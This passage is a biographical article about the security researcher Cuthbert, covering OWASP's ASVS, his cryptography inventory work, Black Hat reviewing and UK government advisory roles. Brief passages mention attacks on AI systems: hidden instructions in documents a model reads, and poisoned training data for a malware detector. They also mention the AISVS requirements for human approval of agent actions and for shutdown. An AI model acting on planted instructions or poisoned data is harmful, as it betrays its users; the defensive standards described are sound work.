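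Cuthbert has therefore been a leader of every major version since 2014, longer than anyone else on the current list. His share of the text is harder to judge, because OWASP credited him as a lead author for version 2.0 but only as a project leader for 3.0, and by 5.0 a large group was writing the document.

### Adoption and criticism

The best evidence of adoption comes from organisations that have built their own schemes on the standard. CREST, which accredits security testing companies, runs a programme for firms that test applications against the ASVS and its counterpart for mobile apps. The App Defense Alliance, an industry group, based its security profile for web applications on the ASVS. OWASP also lists organisations that use the standard, including SERPRO, the Brazilian government's data processing company, and the security firm NVISO, which uses it as a baseline for penetration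 tests, but OWASP does not check how they use it. OWASP's count of some 47,000 downloads is even weaker evidence, since many people who download a standard never apply it.

Critics of version 4 said it was too hard to start using. Level 1 was supposed to be the bare minimum, but it contained 131 requirements. *What's New in ASVS 5.0*, a review of the new version by the software company SoftwareMill, reports that many teams avoided the standard altogether or adopted parts of it without completing Level 1. The levels were also badly spaced, with only about 20 requirements separating Level 3 from Level 2.

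Level 1 had grown so large because it included requirements that a tester could check from outside, without seeing the code. Yet version 4.0.3 described such black-box testing as "not an effective assurance activity". In version 5.0 the team dropped this compromise by making Level 1 smaller and stating that black-box testing alone is not enough, because a reviewer needs access to internal material such as code and documentation. Curphey had made much the same argument about penetration testing in 2004, when he and Cuthbert were working on the first Testing Guide.

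The team also expanded Level 3 to about 90 requirements beyond Level 2, more than half of them new. One requires a plan to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. The team removed other requirements. For example, it dropped a rule that applications should overwrite sensitive data in memory after use, because in most cases developers had no practical way to do it.

SoftwareMill saw people argue most about the change to passwords. Version 4.0.3 required at least 12 characters. Version 5.0 requires only 8 but strongly recommends 15, to match guidance from the American standards institute NIST.

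Making Level 1 easier was probably the right decision if teams would otherwise have ignored the standard. But an application at Level 1 of version 5.0 has met fewer requirements than one at Level 1 of version 4, so customers now have to ask about the version as well as the level. The team also renumbered everything and reworded almost every requirement. Companies with contracts or tools based on version 4 have to convert them, though OWASP provides a table of the changes.

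### A separate standard for AI

Version 5.0 has no requirements specific to artificial intelligence. The team left them out deliberately, and SoftwareMill quotes its explanation that AI "is worth a separate standard". An application that uses a language model still needs everything in the ASVS, such as safe handling of file names. It also has weaknesses that ordinary applications lack. Someone may tamper with the model's training data, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read.

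OWASP covers these in the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS). The *Preface* to a draft limits the standard's requirements to risks in the AI itself, including its data, models and agents, and leaves general application security to other standards. An agent here is an AI system that can take actions, such as calling other programs.

In 2025 SoftwareMill described the AISVS as at an early stage, with no release date. OWASP has since published version 1.0, and as of 2026 volunteers are working on a minor update. The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. OWASP modelled it on the ASVS, and both use three levels. One requirement is that the credentials identifying an agent change on a fixed schedule. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a guide for company security chiefs by Beard, a security consultant, highlights others that require human approval of an agent's high-impact actions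 and a way to shut it down.

Manico founded the AISVS and leads it with Otto Sulin, Rico Komenda and Russ Memisyazici. Cuthbert's only connection with it appears to be through the older standard.

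## Santander, Black Hat, government advice and views on AI, 2017 to 2026

Cuthbert left SensePost for Banco Santander, the Spanish banking group, in 2017. Black Hat's speaker biography for its late 2016 European conference still listed him as SensePost's chief operating officer. A year later, Black Hat introduced him as Santander's global head of cyber security research. The Org, an online directory of company staff, lists his start date as September 2017. That date fits both Black Hat descriptions, but no stronger source confirms it.

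Daniel Barriuso also joined Santander from BP that year, as global head of information security. He had earlier held security posts at ABN AMRO, the bank that dropped Cuthbert after his arrest. It is unclear whether the two men knew each other from there.

### Research inside a bank

Most of a bank's security staff handle immediate work, such as watching for alarms, blocking suspicious logins, installing updates and cleaning up after break-ins. A research group has time to study slower problems, such as how criminals are changing their methods and which defences the bank will need in a few years. Cuthbert told Recorded Future, in the interview published in January 2020, that his side of the bank was "not fully operational" and could therefore step back a little.

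One of his examples was skimming, in which criminals copy the data from a payment card, often with a device hidden in a cash machine. He thought it "silly" that this was still a problem. Another example was how to make online banking safe for customers on any network. He said he looked for work that would help the most people among hundreds of thousands of employees and about 160 million customers. The group also designed and built prototype hardware. According to ITWeb, he also worked with start-ups, venture capital firms, universities and independent researchers.

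He described himself as a relaxed manager who handed out tasks and let people choose when to do them. When hiring, he paid less attention to CVs than to what a candidate was obsessed with, which he preferred to find out over coffee.

### Fines and threat intelligence

Cuthbert said in the same interview that he had never expected to be "very pro-legislation" but supported the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This European Union law took effect in 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. He supported it because, as a penetration tester, he had seen companies that did not care what happened to people's data. A company that lost its customers' records would call the attack sophisticated, apologise and hire some consultants, while the customers dealt with the consequences. The company had little reason to spend millions preventing a loss that mostly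 harmed other people.

He gave British Airways as an example of what the law could do, calling its penalty "one hell of a fine". At the time, the British regulator had only proposed a fine of £183 million. In October 2020 it reduced the amount to £20 million, which was still the largest fine it had issued.

On a podcast run by Recorded Future, he was more sceptical about threat intelligence, the information about attackers and their methods that Recorded Future and other specialist firms sell to companies. He thought newer firms were competing to publish dramatic exposés of hacking groups whose techniques were "pretty vanilla". A bank can block the servers a gang is using this week if it learns their addresses, but it can do very little with the knowledge of which country's hackers used a VPN, a common way to disguise where a connection comes from.

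Cuthbert accepted that good threat intelligence saves work, because no company has time to collect it all itself. But he thought the buyer had to know its own risks first, since no supplier could work them out for it.

### Security staff and developers

Cuthbert was more critical of his own profession. In Microsoft's October 2021 interview, *Practical tips on how to use application security testing and testing standards*, he said the gap between security and development was "still too wide". He said security people had constantly belittled developers: "I was part of that, and we were wrong."

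He blamed some of the trouble on timing. Ten years earlier, a company would typically build an application, arrange a penetration test for the week before the launch and go live on Monday. Cuthbert called this the "worst mistake ever". If testers find a serious design flaw that late, the company can only delay the launch or go ahead with the flaw. He wanted companies to run automatic checks every time a developer submits code, and to work out early on all the ways someone might attack the application.

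He did not expect developers to keep up with every new kind of vulnerability, which he considered the security team's job. His example was deserialization, in which a program turns data it has received back into working objects. In a badly written program, an attacker can craft the data so that rebuilding the objects runs the attacker's own commands. A security team could review all of an organisation's code each month, see which developers kept making this mistake, and meet them to find out whether they needed training or better tools. Cuthbert compared this plan, which was meant to win developers' trust, to *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

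He made the same argument on 10 June 2022 at WebExpo, a conference for web developers and designers. The abstract of his talk, *Git Push & Git Impact*, acknowledged that security tools were hard to use and "frankly make life miserable" for the people building software. It called for "less friction, less no" and more offers of help. Automatic checks can cause friction too, because developers soon learn to ignore a tool that often raises false alarms.

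### An inventory of cryptography

By the time of that talk, Cuthbert was probably already working on a project to find weak cryptography in open source code. Dark Reading's *Cracking Weak Cryptography Before Quantum Computing Does* (2023) reported that he and three others had spent a year and a half scanning some 4,500 projects. The others were Mark Carney of Quantum Village, Niroshan Rajadurai of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Benjamin Rodes of Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

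They were preparing for quantum computers. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a much larger one. If that number is large enough, no ordinary computer can find them in a useful time, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Post-quantum algorithms rely instead on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

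An organisation has to find every place it uses RSA before it can replace the algorithm. The team's solution was a cryptographic bill of materials, which lists the cryptography in a piece of software.

A plain text search cannot produce a reliable list. Suppose a Java program makes a hash, a short fingerprint of some data, with the instruction MessageDigest.getInstance(name). Here "name" stands for an algorithm the developer chose elsewhere, perhaps in another file. Searching for "SHA-1", an old hash algorithm, will find every comment that mentions it but won't show whether this instruction uses it, and searching for the instruction won't show which algorithm it uses.

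The team used CodeQL, GitHub's program for analysing code without running it. CodeQL turns a program into a database that users can search with queries. In the Java example, a query can start where the developer wrote "SHA-1" and follow that value from function to function to the instruction that makes the hash. According to GitHub's *Addressing post-quantum cryptography with CodeQL* (2023), the same tracing can recover other settings, such as key length.

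Programming libraries have different names for the same operation, so the team first described general concepts in CodeQL and then linked each library's instructions to them. A general query about hashes can then cover every linked library. It will miss the rest, so the lists improve as people add more libraries. GitHub could run one query on up to 1,000 projects at once, so the whole collection needed at least five runs.

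Nearly half the projects used RSA and about a quarter used SHA-1. Dark Reading describes both as insecure on today's computers. This is right for SHA-1, but RSA with a long key still resists any ordinary computer. Some uses of SHA-1 are also harmless, such as detecting accidental damage to a file. The figures therefore measure how much code needs checking, and the share that is vulnerable is probably smaller.

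The four released their tools for free on 6 December 2023 at Black Hat Europe in London, in a talk called "The Magnetic Pull of Mutable Protection". The talk was about cryptographic agility, the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding the software around them. A developer can change one line if an application takes the algorithm's name from a single setting, but the same change may take months if the name appears in hundreds of files.

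Cuthbert told Dark Reading that he wanted to scan every project on GitHub, "which is ambitious, but it's going to happen", and then study the encryption in low-power devices and embedded hardware. The team does not appear to have published results from either. Microsoft later recommended GitHub's explanation of the method in a guide to making a cryptographic inventory, but this is weak evidence of wider adoption because both companies took part in the project.

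The work was a joint effort, and it is hard to say how much of it was Cuthbert's. The analysis engine was GitHub's, and he had described himself in 2020 as bad at writing code. CryptoMon, by contrast, belongs to Santander's research team, which put it on GitHub in July 2024. It monitors the cryptography in network traffic using eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run safely inside the operating system's core. Such a tool can be useful for bought-in products whose source code the bank cannot read. CryptoMon seems to have reached few people outside the bank, since it had only 28 GitHub stars by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software.

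RUSI credits Cuthbert with open source and community projects on "cryptographic transparency" and "post-quantum readiness", which fits this work well. Santander's own move to new encryption is separate. Jaime Gómez García presented the bank's plan in 2025, and *Quantum safety timelines in the financial sector* divided it into three waves. The bank would begin with work that did not depend on anyone else, then move to post-quantum algorithms, and finally clean up what was left. His chart ran to 2035.

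### Choosing talks for Black Hat

Cuthbert had helped choose the talks at earlier Black Hat conferences in London. He told Recorded Future that he served on the review boards for the American and European events, and he also sat on the board for Black Hat's training courses. Black Hat listed him among about 30 reviewers for Europe in 2020. Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade show, described him in an undated biography as a guest member of the American board, so his position there may at first have been temporary.

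Black Hat issues a call for papers, and researchers who want to speak send in written proposals. The reviewers read each one and argue about it in messages and calls. Cuthbert said this normally took two or three months of solid work, and that the phone calls for the 2019 US conference alone took nearly 20 hours.

Many proposals were incomplete or made no sense, and in others the author had buried the interesting discovery in the middle. When Cuthbert suspected that a badly explained idea was good, he arranged a video call and asked the author what problem they were trying to solve. He had helped some of them rewrite their proposals. He advised newcomers to submit even if they doubted their work was good enough, and to show the text first to a non-technical friend who would be honest about it.

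This help probably matters most to researchers who have never spoken at a large conference or who find it hard to write in English. It also makes the reviewer less impartial, because someone who has spent an hour improving a proposal may want it to succeed. A board with many members can correct for that if the other members know about the call.

Reviewers also learn of new attacks long before the public does. Cuthbert said he felt privileged to see what might change the industry in six months' time.

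In 2025 he chaired the panel at Black Hat Asia where reviewers discussed the year's submissions, according to Conference Intel's *Locknote*. He was standing in for Jeff Moss, the founder of Black Hat. Besides the cryptography talk, Black Hat listed Cuthbert as a speaker in Europe in 2016, 2017 and 2020, and in Las Vegas in 2024. Some of those appearances may also have been panels.

### Advising the government

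Moss and Cuthbert also sit on the Government Cyber Advisory Board (GCAB), a group of outside experts who advise the British government on the security of its own systems. Applications to join the first board closed on 6 June 2022. The UK government's *Government Cyber Security Advisory Board* (2022), which used an earlier name for the body, said its main task was to help the government keep a promise made in January 2022, that every public sector organisation would be able to withstand known vulnerabilities and methods of attack by 2030.

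Bella Powell, the government's cyber director, wrote in *Calling all cyber security professionals* (2024) that the board had been at work since October 2022, and that its members had challenged her team's thinking and put the team in touch with academic research. She was looking for new members, especially people who knew about AI, offensive security, incident response or digital forensics. According to the UK government's notice for applicants, *Government Cyber Advisory Board*, members join as individuals and not on behalf of their employers. The full board meets four times a year, and smaller groups meet informally in between.

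On 18 June 2025 the government announced a board of 21 people, with Cuthbert as "industry co-chair" alongside Powell, an official. RUSI shortens his title to "Industry Chair". The UK government's *New plans to supercharge UK cyber sector* also listed people from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google DeepMind. Other members included Jen Ellis, who later criticised the government's plans for a researchers' defence, and Thomas Harvey, the head of information security at Santander's British bank. Cuthbert may have served before 2025, because the list of "new" members included at least one person who had been on the first board.

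The GCAB is separate from the National Cyber Advisory Board, which considers the security of the whole country, including its businesses and charities. In early 2025 Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, and Sharon Barber, formerly of Lloyds Banking Group, co-chaired that board. Over the previous year, its members had worked on quantum computing, a code of practice for AI security and proposals for a law on ransomware. Cuthbert was not among the 15 members named in the UK government's *The National Cyber Advisory Board*.

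He has also advised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In January 2024, ITWeb's *Keynote at Security Summit to explore the impact of GenAI* described him as a member of its Cyber Technology External Advisory Group. RUSI instead names the department's Cyber Resilience Expert Advisory Group. These may be two groups, or one that changed its name. In June 2025, the prime minister moved responsibility for the government's own cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as techUK's *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security* reported. Cuthbert became a RUSI fellow the same year, according to Champions Speakers.

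Members of the GCAB can question a plan, propose another and tell officials how companies have handled the same problem, but they cannot order a ministry to replace an old computer system or fund the replacement. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (January 2026) confirms that each department remains accountable for its own security.

That plan is the clearest public evidence of the board's work. DSIT wrote it "in close consultation" with the GCAB, departments, other public bodies and companies. The government admitted in the plan that it could not meet the 2030 target. It estimated that 28 per cent of its technology was outdated and therefore highly vulnerable, and its audits had found widespread weaknesses in basics such as keeping track of equipment and planning for attacks. The government responded with a new central unit with more than £210 million to spend.

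DSIT wrote that it had learned the value of strong central direction from international and industry partners. Some of that advice may have come from the GCAB, but the plan does not credit any measure to it or to Cuthbert. Asif Matadar, a member of the board since the beginning, said in the 2025 announcement that it had already brought "concrete improvements", but he was judging his own work and gave no example. The government blamed the missed target on years of underinvestment, so the miss is not good evidence against the advisers.

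### AI, from 2024

On 4 June 2024 Cuthbert gave the keynote at a security conference in Johannesburg, about what AI would mean for his audience. Mzekandaba (2024), in *Don’t view AI as a thing of despair, says cyber security expert*, reports that he disagreed both with those who feared for their jobs and with cynics in the security world. He expected AI to make people "super-capable" and to create new work for data engineers, ethics specialists and security engineers who understood AI.

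Mzekandaba presented Cuthbert's optimism alongside a 2023 World Economic Forum forecast of 69 million new jobs and 83 million job losses worldwide by 2027. The forecast supports Cuthbert's prediction of new roles but implies a net loss of 14 million jobs.

Much of the new work would involve data. Cuthbert said that most vulnerabilities were "data-driven" and that the data used to train AI models had to be clean. For example, if an attacker slips malicious programs labelled as harmless into the data used to train a malware detector, the model may later let similar programs through. Four years after complaining that the industry produced too many threat intelligence reports, he also suggested using AI to write and read them.

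He then asked whether AI models could exploit errors, find vulnerabilities and absorb information better than he could, and answered, "Based on my opinion, the answer is no." He said models were only as good as the input people gave them, and that instructing one was like talking to a seven-year-old.

This view was reasonable for the models of mid-2024 but is now out of date. A preview version of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). In earlier tests on Firefox, Anthropic's Claude Opus had found 22, 14 of them highly severe. The severity of the 271 is not public, so the two results are not fully comparable. Still, Firefox's code has been open to human experts for more than twenty years, and very few of them could have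 found that many flaws alone. Cuthbert does not appear to have revised his answer publicly.

By 2025 his focus had moved from AI's effect on jobs to how AI is controlled. In the abstract for a WebExpo talk, he used two characters from the 1987 film *RoboCop* to describe what AI might become. Murphy, a murdered policeman whom a company rebuilds as a cyborg, stood for AI that is precise, ethical and protective. ED-209, the same company's police robot, was a warning about putting "power over control and ambition over accountability". In the film, ED-209 shoots an executive dead during a demonstration, even though he has dropped his gun.

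The abstract promised a "roadmap" towards the first kind of AI but named no steps. Murphy is also a doubtful model of accountability, because the company has secretly programmed him never to arrest its senior executives.
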